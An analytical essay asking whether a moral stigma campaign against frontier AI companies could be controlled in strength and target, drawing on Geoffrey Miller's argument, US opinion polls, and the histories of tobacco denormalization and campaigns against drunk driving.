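# Moral stigma against frontier AI development: can its strength and its target be controlled?

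## What would it mean to stigmatize frontier AI development?

Frontier AI development is the building of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A few companies do this, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some people who think it endangers humanity want to slow or stop it, and they propose making it shameful as one way to do so. If they succeeded, people would view a job at one of these companies the way they now view a job selling cigarettes. Good graduates would turn down offers, pension funds would sell their shares, customers would keep quiet about whose model they use, and politicians who took money from the companies would have to explain why.

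All of this can happen without a law, but it requires a great many people to hold a particular kind of opinion and act on it. Can those who start such a campaign control how severe the stigma becomes and who bears it?

### Stigma and its kinds

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Stigma* (1963), defined stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting". He wrote about individuals, such as people with a criminal record or a history of mental illness, whom others treated as tainted once they found out about it. In *Discursive Struggles and Contested Stigma Extensions*, a study of the US tobacco industry, Aranda, Vaara and colleagues (2024) stress that the discredit depends on the audience, so the same fact can ruin someone's reputation in one town but not in another.

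Bruce Link and Jo Phelan (2001), also sociologists, broke the process into parts. People pick out a difference, label it, tie the label to a stereotype, and begin to separate "them" from "us". The labelled people then lose status and face discrimination, for example when they look for work or a home. Link and Phelan add that stigmatizing people takes power. Patients on a psychiatric ward may mock some of the staff as "pill pushers", but the staff keep their salaries and their standing, so the label never becomes a stigma. This condition matters for AI because the would-be targets are well paid and work for some of the richest companies in the world.

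Stigma attaches to what others think a person or firm is, more than to what that person or firm did on some occasion. Nobody is in charge of it, and it has no fixed term. It therefore differs from criticism, boycotts and legal penalties. A critic who says that a company released a model too early makes a claim that the company can answer, and the two may go on respecting each other. A boycott usually comes with a demand and ends when the company gives in. A court imposes a legal penalty on a named defendant, in a stated amount, and the defendant can appeal.

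Organizations can carry stigma too, and Aranda and colleagues borrow a distinction between event stigma and core stigma. Event stigma comes from a single episode, such as a bankruptcy, and tends to fade. Core stigma comes from what an organization does every day in order to exist. Their example is abortion providers in North America. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice and newspapers report it, the company faces event stigma, and it can apologize and fix the product. If a company is stigmatized for training ever more capable models, it can remedy that only by leaving the business. Stigmatizing frontier AI development would therefore mean attaching core stigma to the companies that do it.

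Core stigma becomes industry stigma when it covers every firm that shares the practice. Careful firms suffer along with careless ones, because the objection is to what both normally do. The damage can be large. Aranda and colleagues list the withdrawal of important audiences and the loss of access to resources. They also note that groups hold different values, so some can see an industry as disgraceful while others see it as perfectly respectable.

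Three more terms describe what a campaigner would have to control. Dose is the amount and severity of condemnation that reaches an audience. Steering means keeping the condemnation on a chosen target, such as one practice, one firm or a group of leaders. Spillover is the spread of stigma from that target to people or activities that are linked to it or resemble it. A bank that lends to a disgraced company can be stigmatized by association. A firm that trains a small model to read X-rays has no dealings with OpenAI, but the two may look alike to an outsider. Aranda and colleagues report that in industries with core stigma, stigma spreads more commonly by similarity than by association.

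### Geoffrey Miller's argument

In May 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller set out in detail how stigma might slow AI. Miller was forecasting whether anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, by 2043. Many forecasters, Miller wrote, treat technical difficulty as the deciding factor and assume that talent and money will keep arriving. Miller thought both could stop arriving because the public might come to see AI research as evil. Miller called this revolt a "backlash", though researchers on protest often keep that word for a reaction against a campaign that strengthens the campaign's opponents or weakens its support.

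Miller argued that two centuries of fiction, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, have prepared people to distrust artificial minds, so a trigger for stigma need only connect that distrust to something in the news. Miller expected three main triggers. The first was unemployment, especially among professionals such as lawyers, accountants and programmers, who are educated and politically active and would have time to organize once out of work. The second was sexual uses of AI, including deepfake pornography, sexbots and chatbots that imitate someone's neighbour or former partner. The third was violence by people who misuse AI, such as terrorists with drones or hackers who take over self-driving cars.

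Outrage of this kind would then cut off four resources.

AI developers would lose talent first. Miller pointed out that AI researchers are used to prestige and have no experience of being despised. They could also earn good money with the same skills in cybersecurity or computer games. Funding would go next, as investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons added AI to the list. Miller relied on the psychology of disgust, in which people treat whatever touches a tainted thing as tainted too. A small AI laboratory inside a large corporation could taint the whole company, and its owners would have to choose between selling the laboratory and watching the share price fall. Suppliers would be third to withdraw. Miller's list included chipmakers, cloud companies, banks, law firms and caterers, as well as landlords and daycare centres that would refuse researchers' families.

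The fourth resource was legal permission. Miller expected stigma to lead to new laws, but only later and as a weaker effect. Legislators from rival parties seldom agree to restrict something until the public already finds it repugnant, as happened with poison gas after the First World War and with human cloning in the 1990s. Stigma can act before legislators agree. It also brings its own enforcement, because people who think an activity is evil will watch for it among their friends and colleagues and report it. Without that moral feeling, determined developers can hide their work from the law. For these reasons Miller thought public sentiment could slow AI more than even the harshest global regulation.

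This account depends mostly on spillover. The parent company, the bank and the caterer matter only because disgust spreads to them from the laboratory. If it didn't spread, two of the four resources would be largely safe. A campaigner who wants both Miller's results and a narrow target for the condemnation therefore has conflicting goals.

Nearly every trigger on Miller's list is a harm from narrow AI, meaning systems built for one purpose, while most advocates of a pause worry about general systems more capable than people. Outrage over sexbots might lead only to a ban on sexbots and leave frontier developers untouched. Miller answers that the public will notice what the harms have in common, that separate grievances will feed one latent fear of AI, and that activists who began with different complaints will join forces as the larger threat becomes clear. That is possible, but it gives up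 much of the control over the stigma's target, because a movement that forms this way condemns AI in general and affects frontier developers only as part of it.

An early reader of the essay objected that the short-term benefits of AI would be too great for outrage to turn into coordinated action, and that AI research is easier to do in private than nuclear or genetic work, which needs controlled materials or special laboratories. The reader added that nuclear power had slowed, yet few people think ill of nuclear scientists. Miller replied that stigma had already held back behaviour genetics, evolutionary psychology, intelligence research and the study of sex differences. According to Miller, activists had deterred students from entering these fields, cut off government grants and driven their papers out of leading journals.

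Miller knows one of these fields from working in it, but the reply includes no figures, and a participant is not the most neutral judge of why a field stayed small. The comparison is also loose, because those fields depend on universities and public grants, where a few disapproving committees can do great damage, while frontier developers depend on investors and paying customers. Miller also describes the researchers who stayed as selected for stubbornness and thick skins, which suggests that stigma changes who does the work as well as how many do it.

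In the same discussion, Miller wrote that the world would need "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades but not so much that anyone physically hurt researchers or executives. Another participant, who also wanted AGI work to stop, replied that nobody could calibrate stigma that way and that trying would only paralyse the people who ought to act. If an unstable person turned violent, the participant argued, that person alone would be guilty. Neither said how a campaigner would measure the amount of stigma or reduce it. The disagreement is no longer hypothetical, since Miller called in 2025 for the ostracism of AI companies' staff and people have attacked AI executives.

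### What the public thinks now

Miller predicted public hostility, and Americans have become fairly hostile. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey institute. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities in both parties said too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), which is unusual agreement for an American political question.

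The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

A single poll can mislead because answers depend on the wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, therefore compared five surveys of randomly selected respondents and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In one of the five, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

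Concern about AI is widespread, but it has not risen steadily. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was 52% again in 2026, despite three years of rapid progress in AI and the news coverage that came with it. People who were already concerned may have become more so, which this question would not measure, but a campaigner should not assume that dislike of AI rises by itself.

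Most people don't want AI development to end, either. Quinnipiac offered a choice of four paces, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. A CBS News poll that month, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found Americans in favour of slowing development and against stopping it. When asked which worried them more, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose people using AI to do harm, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Much of the public's fear is therefore about people who misuse AI, and only indirectly about the companies that build it.

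Meanwhile more than a billion people use AI. In the United States, about one adult in four uses a chatbot every day, and majorities think the technology is advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). These groups must overlap to some extent. Opinion is often more favorable outside the United States. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports Gallup results from 37 countries, and in 34 of them more adults felt positive than negative. Gallup also found that rich countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful, a pattern it named the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). If that pattern is real, people keep using AI despite their worry, and familiarity doesn't relieve it.

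Disapproval on this scale is still not stigma. In one model that Aranda and colleagues discuss, an organization becomes stigmatized in two steps. Individuals first judge that its conduct clashes with their values, and those judgments then combine into a shared view that people act on. Opinion polls, which cover worry, speed and trust, capture only the first step. A pollster measuring stigma would ask people whether they would be embarrassed if their daughter took a job at Anthropic, or whether they would want an OpenAI engineer on the school board. In Link and Phelan's terms, there is a label, and the distrust of company leaders looks like the start of a stereotype, but the polls show no separation of "them" from "us" and no loss of status.

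Leaders of frontier AI developers are now among those calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. A hostile audience may see this as an admission of guilt, but it makes the leaders harder to portray as villains to other people.

### Is AI already a moral matter?

Some psychologists have tried to measure how far people treat AI as a question of right and wrong, which is closer to stigma. The most direct attempt is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues. They first analysed moral language in news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI was moralized about as much as vaccines and genetically modified food. Moralization rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, according to a summary of the work that the blog Marginal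 Revolution reprinted in March 2026.

They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed each use outright. Most of these opponents gave the answers that psychologists take as signs of a moral conviction: they would object whatever the benefits, they thought a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and they thought it was wrong regardless of local custom. The researchers gave some participants a task 75 and 573 days later in which using AI could help them. A person one standard deviation higher on the earlier moralization score used AI 42% less. So the attitude lasts, and people act on it even when using AI could help them.

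The finding most relevant to steering stigma is that participants' moral reactions to different uses of AI, including art, legal tools and romantic companions, were so closely correlated that a single underlying factor described them best. People who condemned one use tended to condemn the others. If that holds generally, the readiest supporters of a campaign against frontier developers would be people who object to AI itself.

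By contrast, *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports that the moral judgments of 587 Americans on 100 applications varied in systematic, predictable ways from one application to the next. A Swiss survey, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), found both a general shift against AI and differences between uses. Between its two waves, the share of answers that called a use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.87% to 30.09%. Acceptance fell in five of the seven scenarios, but in both waves it was lowest for high-stakes decisions such as releasing prisoners and much higher for detecting fake news. The findings are compatible because people differ in how much they condemn AI overall, and nearly everyone condemns some uses more than others. A campaigner therefore has some room to choose which uses to stigmatize.

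All three studies, however, are about *using* AI. A person can refuse to look at AI art and have no opinion of the engineer who trained the model, whose standing the proposal is meant to lower. Evidence on what happens when condemnation reaches the people behind a practice has to come from older campaigns.

Campaigners condemned tobacco, drunk driving and fur for many years, and each case left a record of how strong the stigma became and where it spread. The cases are useful to compare because campaigners targeted an industry in the first, an act in the second and a product in the third.

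## How did the tobacco industry become stigmatized, and whom did the stigma reach?

The share of American adults who smoked fell from 33.2% in 1980 to 15.1% in 2016. By then, a national pharmacy chain had stopped selling cigarettes, and critics of sugar were calling it the new tobacco. This happened even though the cigarette companies had money and political allies and resisted throughout, so people who hope to stigmatize another rich industry tend to start with this case.

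### Thirty-seven years of argument

Aranda and colleagues traced the change through 11,007 articles on tobacco and smoking that five major newspapers published between 1980 and 2016. They used a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to appear together and treats each cluster as a topic. After comparing models with 10 to 100 topics, they chose one with 50, including nicotine dependence, smoking bans in bars and the fate of tobacco farmers. The model let them track when each topic rose and fell and which side featured in it. They then read 367 of the most representative articles and coded by hand how accusers and companies argued.

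The study by Aranda and colleagues begins in 1980, sixteen years after the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesperson on public health, published an influential report on smoking. They left out earlier years partly because they could not get comparable newspapers in digital form. They also cite the tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz, who holds that cigarette consumption per person began to drop only around 1980, when a grassroots movement for non-smokers' rights took hold. If Glantz is right, that movement did more to reduce smoking than sixteen years of official warnings.

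From 1980 to 1992 the tobacco industry and its accusers argued about harm. The accusers publicized medical findings and made a moral case, mainly about second-hand smoke, which injures people who never chose to smoke. In 1989 an official of a flight attendants' association said that attendants would give their lives to help passengers in an emergency, but not so that passengers could smoke. The companies tried to sustain doubt about the harm. In 1990 a vice president of Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, said that no study had found a scientifically significant risk to non-smokers in workplaces or public places. Two years later the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, conceded that smoking carried risks but said that practically everyone knew about them. This claim was useful to the companies in court, because a customer who knows the risk has arguably accepted it.

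That defence had won the companies their earlier lawsuits, but it began to fail in the second phase, from 1993 to 2010, when accusers turned from the product to the companies' conduct. At a congressional hearing in 1994, Democrats showed the head of Brown & Williamson scores of the company's files, which suggested that it knew nicotine was addictive and designed its cigarettes accordingly. Jeffrey Wigand, its former head of research, said that company officials had destroyed documents and suppressed research into safer cigarettes. The company's lawyers called Wigand a "shoplifter, spouse abuser and chronic liar", and the company threatened to sue CBS for libel.

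After the largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states in 1998, newspapers shifted their coverage to smoking bans and cigarette taxes, and some of the industry's old allies turned against it. Tobacco growers who had long opposed restrictions began urging other growers to switch crops.

In the third phase, from 2011 to 2016, the argument was about what counts as normal. Officials and anti-smoking groups publicized the falling number of smokers and pressed for graphic warnings on packets. The companies mostly declined to comment and chose a few rules to fight. They were also now defending smokers' dignity. An executive at Commonwealth Brands objected that graphic warnings would only "stigmatize smokers and denormalize smoking".

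Aranda and colleagues call the stigma "partial and contested" in all three phases, meaning that some of the public never accepted it and that the companies kept disputing it, sometimes successfully. In 1992, newspapers were still reporting that some people saw no conclusive proof that smoking caused cancer, and around 2006 smokers' advocates were calling smoking bans discrimination. The stigma grew because each new charge was added to the older ones, even though no argument ended in full agreement.

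Nobody directed this process. Flight attendants wanted clean air at work, state officials wanted to recover their medical costs, and Wigand was fighting a former employer. Their combined actions produced the stigma, and none of them could have controlled its strength or ended it.

The study has limits that matter to anyone copying its method. Aranda and colleagues inferred that an argument was settling from three signs: coverage declined, accusers' arguments outnumbered the companies', and company spokespeople conceded points. The concessions are good evidence, but the decline in coverage is weaker evidence because editors also drop a subject when readers tire of it. The researchers could not tell from newspapers what readers privately thought, and they say their design cannot establish causes. They did not measure how much stigma contributed to the fall in smoking. They also warn that the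 sequence from harm to blame to norms may be unique to tobacco. Gambling, for example, has gained acceptance although its harms are well known.

According to Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work, 75% of people in a 1988 survey in Western Australia found tobacco industry representatives "not at all believable", compared with 69% for used car salesmen. Companies there were still publicly denying that smoking caused disease. In South Australia in the late 1990s, 80% of respondents, and 74% of smokers, thought the companies mostly or always failed to tell the truth about smoking and health. So most people in Australia disbelieved the industry years before the American lawsuits exposed its files, and many of them kept buying cigarettes.

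### Did attacking the industry reduce smoking?

Health campaigners have tried to denormalize both smoking and the companies that profit from it. Voigt (2013), in *If you smoke, you stink*, describes a British health service advert against smoking in which a man in a bar approaches a young woman, smells her, looks disgusted and excuses himself. The advert gives no information about health. The American "truth" campaign attacked the companies, and in one of its adverts activists piled body bags around a tobacco company's headquarters. The Canadian Non-Smokers' Rights Association's page *Tobacco Industry Denormalization* links to a report on what "the Smoke Folk" have in common with organized crime. A campaign against frontier AI developers would resemble the campaigns against tobacco companies.

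Public health researchers reviewed the 60 peer-reviewed articles published by the end of 2010 that measured how anti-industry campaigns and beliefs affected smoking and attitudes. They concluded that the strategy works on whole populations. The results were best for young people: fewer smoked or started smoking where such campaigns ran or where they believed that the companies lied. In one comparison of US states, youth smoking fell nearly twice as fast in states with anti-industry campaigns as in states without them. Adult smokers who distrusted the companies were also more likely to say they meant to quit.

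The evidence was mixed on whether the campaigns changed people's intention to smoke, and on whether they changed views of the industry and its regulation. The mixed evidence on views of the industry should worry anyone who plans to use the method on AI, because their main aim would be to change the company's standing. Most of these researchers measured how many people smoked, not whether tobacco companies found it harder to hire chemists or borrow money.

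The studies were also weakly designed. Two-thirds used cross-sectional surveys, which measured beliefs and smoking at one point in time instead of following the same people. Such surveys can show that teenagers who think cigarette companies lie are less likely to smoke, but not whether the belief came first. Teenagers who already smoke have a reason to think better of the companies. All smoking outcomes were self-reported, and the foundation that ran the national "truth" campaign paid for many of the studies of it.

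Three randomized trials, which are better able to establish cause, tested whether adverts about the industry's deceptions lowered teenagers' intention to smoke, and none found that they did. The reviewers replied that seeing a few adverts in a classroom is a poor substitute for years of exposure, and that in one trial only 34% of participants correctly identified what the anti-industry adverts were about. These objections are reasonable, but they leave the case for the campaigns dependent on the studies least able to separate the campaigns' effects from those of everything else happening at the time. There is even less evidence of an effect on adults. Voigt cites a study of smokers in four countries that linked beliefs about the industry to the intention to quit but found no effect on quitting.

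Meanwhile, governments raised cigarette taxes, banned smoking indoors and restricted advertising, and doctors kept producing evidence that smoking causes disease. These are alternatives to stigma as explanations for the decline in smoking, but they can also create stigma. Tobacco in Australia's *The profound effects of the denormalisation of smoking* lists smoke-free laws, limits on advertising and shop displays, and plain packaging among the things that made smoking seem less normal. An indoor smoking ban protects bar staff, but it also makes smokers publicly visible as people who have to stand outside.

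Voigt reports an American estimate that if campaigns made smoking as socially unacceptable everywhere as it was in California, consumption would fall by 15%, about as much as if a packet cost $1.17 more. The estimate relies on differences between states, and disapproval is hard to separate from policy because voters who dislike smoking are more willing to tax it. Even if the estimate is right, stigma is about as powerful as a moderate tax, which a legislature can set precisely and repeal.

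### What smokers felt

Governments tightened the rules on smoking between 2002 and 2015, but smokers did not feel more stigma with each new law and campaign. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* (East, Hitchman and colleagues, 2019) reports on repeated surveys of 23,831 daily smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The share who agreed that society disapproves of smoking rose from 83% in 2002 to 87% in 2006–2007, then fell to 78% by 2013–2015. The share who said that people important to them thought they should not smoke fell from 89% to 82%.

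East and colleagues expected the opposite and could not settle on an explanation. The smokers who minded disapproval most may have already quit, leaving those who minded it less. The share of daily smokers whose five closest friends were mostly smokers also stayed at about 55% even as smoking became rarer, and a stranger's opinion may count for less among friends who smoke. Newspapers in the same years were calling cigarettes uncool, so the stigma in the press and the stigma that smokers felt could move in different directions.

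Most smokers still felt stigmatized. In a Norwegian survey of 7,792 people from 2011 and 2013, 59.1% agreed that most people think less of a person who smokes (Sæbø and Lund, 2024, *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*). Smokers who were planning to quit agreed most often. Stigma may push people towards quitting, or people who have decided to quit may notice it more. Sæbø and Lund describe the stigma on smokers as a likely unintended consequence of policies that aimed to denormalize smoking.

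People who continue to smoke can turn the public stereotype of smokers on themselves, which is called self-stigma. In *The downside of tobacco control?*, Evans-Polce, Castaldelli-Maia and colleagues (2015) reviewed 30 studies of self-stigma among smokers. They used a model from research on mental illness, in which people become aware of a stereotype, agree with it, apply it to themselves, and then suffer for it, for example by losing confidence.

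Almost all smokers in the studies were aware of the negative stereotype about them, and many agreed with it. But some applied it only to other smokers, such as heavier ones or those who smoked around children. Those who applied it to themselves used words such as "leper", "low-life" and "pathetic". Four studies reported only good effects from the stigma, such as quitting or a lower risk of relapse. Four reported only bad ones, such as relapse, isolation and greater resistance to quitting. Five reported a mixture, and five found no significant effect.

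Evans-Polce and colleagues suggest that smokers may respond to stigma in four ways. Shame may lead them to quit, as campaigners hope, or it may undermine their confidence so that they fail to quit. They may also dismiss the stigma, or become angry and more determined to keep smoking. The reviewers searched for terms such as "shame" and "guilt", which they acknowledge may have biased their sample towards negative findings. They also could not always tell whether self-stigma or the general disapproval of smoking had caused the effects. For these reasons, their review shows that shame can backfire but not how often it does.

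*Resistance to anti-smoking messages related to the higher smoking stigma* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports a South Korean experiment in which 60 men and 60 women who smoked were randomly assigned to watch government adverts showing either what smoking does to the body or smokers being shamed in front of other people. Men's intention to quit rose slightly after either set. Women's average intention score rose from 8.0 to 10.2 after the health adverts but barely changed after the shaming adverts, going from 6.6 to 6.5. Korean society already judges women who smoke more harshly than men who smoke, and the researchers think the women were defending themselves against further insult.

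Each group had only 30 people, and the researchers measured intention to quit right after the adverts, not whether anyone later quit. The women who saw the shaming adverts also started with a lower intention to quit than the other women. Still, the result fits the idea that extra condemnation is least effective on people who already face a lot of it.

Stigma also leads some smokers to hide their habit. In *It's not all about price*, a study of young people in Ireland who roll their own cigarettes, one participant described hiding tobacco from her mother in secret compartments in her bag. Fear and guilt made some participants reluctant to smoke, so the pressure was partly working as intended. But hiding the habit does more damage in a clinic, where Evans-Polce and colleagues found that some smokers concealed it from the people treating them. Voigt notes that such smokers may be less likely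 to seek help with quitting.

### Who ended up with the most of it

In rich countries, the people who still smoke are disproportionately poor. In Scotland, adult smoking fell from 28% in 2003 to 21% in 2016, and the remaining smokers were concentrated in the most disadvantaged areas, according to *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation*. Campaigns that shame smokers in such countries therefore often shame people with less money and status than the campaigners. Voigt cites the suggestion that denormalization became politically possible only once better-off people had largely stopped smoking.

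Whether poorer smokers feel the stigma more is less clear. Evans-Polce and colleagues found four studies on the question, which split evenly. One reason may be that smoking remains ordinary in some poor neighbourhoods, which shelters residents from the stigma. *Perceptions of Smoking Stigma Among African Americans* summarizes American research in which white smokers perceived more smoking stigma than Black or Hispanic smokers did. The researchers suggested that officials may enforce smoking rules less strictly in some neighbourhoods, and that people who already face racial discrimination may pay less attention to disapproval of their smoking.

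Smokers who are sheltered from stigma in their own neighbourhood still face it elsewhere. Some American hospitals and companies refuse to hire smokers, and the World Health Organization adopted the same policy explicitly to help denormalize tobacco. Such a rule keeps a poor smoker out of a job whether or not they feel ashamed. *I'm not strong enough; I'm not good enough. I can't do this*, an interview study of smokers of low socioeconomic status, includes one man's account of a diner screaming at him about the four-metre rule as he walked past an outdoor restaurant with a cigarette.

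The stigma also reached people with lung cancer, whom tobacco control was meant to save. *Stigmatizing attitudes about lung cancer among individuals who smoke cigarettes* describes earlier research in which non-smokers tended to stigmatize people with lung cancer, and blamed them more if they had smoked. Some smokers still accept the stigma. In *As for stigma?*, a study of attitudes to lung cancer screening, a participant called the stigma from tobacco control "a necessary evil" because the measures protected everyone else.

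The stigma then spread to shops that sold tobacco and to rival products. When the pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in 2014, newspapers treated it as a moral stand. *Understanding Community Norms Surrounding Tobacco Sales* cites surveys in which 56% of San Franciscans and 57% of New Yorkers wanted to ban tobacco sales in pharmacies. By 2016 the argument had spread to e-cigarettes, even though they contain no tobacco leaf and their defenders promoted them as a less harmful way to stop smoking. Part of the worry was that young people would take up nicotine, but using e-cigarettes also looked like smoking, and Aranda and colleagues found that the press compared them with cigarettes point by point.

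### Did blaming the companies spare their customers?

In 1998, California's health department wrote that its adverts had moved blame onto the industry, "where it belongs", and had cast smokers as victims instead of villains. Voigt finds this promising. A smoker who learns that a company deliberately kept its customers addicted can be angry with the company instead of ashamed, and anger may be easier to live with.

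The survey evidence is less encouraging. Tobacco in Australia cites a British survey in which fewer than a fifth of respondents thought tobacco companies were honest or ethical. In that survey, 88% held smokers responsible for health problems due to smoking and 55% held the companies responsible, so many evidently blamed both. Campaigners who increase blame for the companies therefore do not necessarily reduce blame for smokers.

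This is an imperfect test of California's claim, because Britain had relied more on adverts about smoking itself, and because holding smokers responsible for their illness is milder than stigmatizing them. No place offers a clean test, since every place that has run a long campaign against the industry has also restricted, taxed and warned against smoking. Campaigns against the industry probably add less to smokers' shame than campaigns against smoking do, but nothing in the record suggests that they undo the shame that other measures create.

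### Where AI differs

Critics of the tobacco industry could point to deaths that had already happened. By the early 1990s, the US government attributed 434,000 deaths a year to smoking, more than alcohol, illegal drugs, car accidents, murder and AIDS combined. All the later charges depended on that medical finding, since a company cannot be guilty of hiding a danger that does not exist. Aranda and colleagues think that an industry can also become stigmatized for moral harm without physical injury. Most critics of frontier AI, however, face a harder task, because they are asking people to condemn companies for a catastrophe that has not happened and that experts disagree about.

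The cigarette was also an unusually convenient target because it is an addictive consumer product that kills people who use it as intended. Addiction weakened the companies' claim that smokers chose freely. Quitting improved a smoker's health and reduced a company's income, so smokers helped the campaign by acting in their own interest. Giving up a chatbot would not protect a user from the dangers that critics of frontier AI fear most, because those would reach users and non-users alike. Critics may also have less to expose, because leaders of AI companies talk openly about the risks of what they are building, whereas tobacco executives publicly denied what their own files showed.

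Stigmatizing the tobacco industry took decades. The 37-year period that Aranda and colleagues cover leaves out the early struggle, and 34 years passed between the Surgeon General's report and the settlement with the states. At that pace, a campaign against AI companies that began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would reach its settlement in 2056. Opinion may move faster now, and three-quarters of Americans already have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But Australians distrusted cigarette makers just as widely in 1988, and the industry was still selling cigarettes there three decades later.

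## Did campaigns against drunk driving work because they condemned an act and not an industry?

Drunk driving became shameful in Britain and the United States while brewers, wine merchants and pubs stayed respectable. Campaigners condemned driving after drinking, and most of them didn't ask anyone to give up alcohol or stop selling it. This case is more encouraging than tobacco for anyone who hopes to stigmatize one part of what AI companies do and leave the rest alone.

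### From bad luck to blame

Drunk driving was illegal long before most people considered it shameful. New York had a law against it in 1910, according to *Traffic Safety* (2004), yet respectable people were still doing it half a century later. *How the war on drunk driving was won* (2024), an essay by the criminologist Nick Cowen in the magazine Works in Progress, describes how his grandfather, an Essex doctor married to a magistrate, sometimes drove home drunk from the opera or the golf club. After one evening at the Glyndebourne opera, his grandfather watched doctors, judges and professors stagger to their cars with keys in hand.

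Americans tended to see deaths from drunk driving as misfortune. In *Politics, Policy Analysis, and the Passage of the National Minimum Drinking Age* (2011), the economist Darren Grant quotes a legal scholar who compared the public's fatalism about road deaths to its attitude towards earthquakes and tornadoes. The press almost ignored drunk driving in the 1970s, Johnny Carson joked about it on television, and 29 states lowered their drinking ages.

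Victims' families did much to change this. In 1980 a driver with earlier drunk-driving convictions killed thirteen-year-old Cari Lightner in California, and her mother, Candy Lightner, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD). The group had two chapters that year, 100 in 1982 and 300 in 47 states by 1984 (Dang 2008, *Statistical Analysis of Alcohol-Related Driving Trends, 1982-2005*). A bereaved mother could point to a dead child, a driver who had chosen to drink, and courts that had let that driver back on the road. John Volpe, a former transportation secretary, told Congress that he had once felt lucky if one television camera stayed ten minutes at a drunk-driving hearing. At a hearing in Oklahoma City in the early 1980s there were four, and two stayed all day.

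MADD joined a movement that had already started, since thirteen states raised their drinking ages between 1976 and 1980. Grant thinks the change in attitudes can only be documented qualitatively, through remarks such as a safety official's comment that Carson's jokes were no longer funny. But *Legal and Social Control Alcohol Impaired Driving California 1983 1994* compared interviews with California drivers in 1983, 1986 and 1994, and found that people of all ages, including heavy drinkers, reported much less drinking before driving. Some may have become ashamed to admit it, but alcohol-related crashes fell over the same years, so much of the change was probably real.

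### Keeping drinkers and brewers out of it

The law helped keep the target narrow by marking where the offence began. States passed "per se" laws, which make it illegal to drive above a set blood-alcohol concentration however well the person is driving. *Drunk Driving Legislation and Traffic Fatalities* (Freeman, 2005) reports that only 15 states had a blood-alcohol limit in 1980. By 2005 every state had a limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre or lower. A breath test could show which drivers were over the limit, and other drinkers had no reason to feel guilty.

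Campaigners also gave drinkers an easy alternative to driving drunk. From 1988 the Harvard School of Public Health persuaded television writers to put designated drivers into their scripts. A designated driver stays sober and takes the rest of the group home. This inconvenienced the group very little and gave the driver a respectable reason to refuse a drink.

Cowen describes a test of this approach in Montana in 2002 and 2003. Over 40% of young adults there said they always arranged a sober driver before going out drinking, but they thought only about 30% of their peers did. Adverts in the west of the state told them, correctly, that most young Montanans did not drink and drive. Afterwards, people in the west had a more accurate view of their peers and were more likely to report using a designated driver than people in the east, where no adverts ran. Alcohol-related deaths in the west also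 fell slightly compared with the east. The researchers did not assign areas at random, and one state is a small sample, but the campaign seems to have changed behaviour by telling people that responsible behaviour was common, without shaming anyone.

A national effect is harder to find. In the surveys that Balmforth (1998) reports, the share of Americans aged 16 to 64 who had driven within two hours of drinking in the past year was 28% in 1991 and 1993, fell to 24% in 1995, and barely changed over the next two years. The drop was modest, and drunk driving had been declining for years before Harvard's campaign began.

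Alcohol companies were willing to help. Anheuser-Busch, the brewer of Budweiser, ran adverts in the 1980s that told drinkers to "know when to say when", and since 1991 American distillers have paid for a foundation that campaigns against drunk driving. The companies could support this message without losing many sales, a compromise that wasn't available to cigarette companies. When a group has a designated driver, the bar loses one customer's drinks for the evening, and the passengers may order more because they have a lift home.

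The companies' support may have made it harder for campaigns to seek measures that would hurt the alcohol trade. The encyclopedia entry *Drinking and Driving* describes a rival public health view that deaths result less from wicked drivers than from a society that depends on cars and builds large taverns in the suburbs "with even larger car parks". Someone who takes that view would want to act on the alcohol trade as well. A review of the economic research, also titled *Drinking and Driving*, lists alcohol taxes among the most effective policies, together with laws that make bars and hosts liable for what their drunk guests do. Both cost sellers money. Yet Dang points out that when the federal beer tax doubled in 1991, it rose by less than three cents a serving. Nobody can say whether a campaign that blamed brewers would have won a higher tax, but a campaign that relied on their goodwill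 was in a poor position to ask for one.

Lightner left MADD in 1985 and later accused it of widening its target. In 2002 she told *The Washington Times* that it had become "neo-prohibitionist" and that she had founded it to deal with drunk driving, not alcohol. By then she had worked as a lobbyist for the alcohol industry, which opposed MADD's push to lower the legal blood alcohol limit from 0.10 to 0.08.

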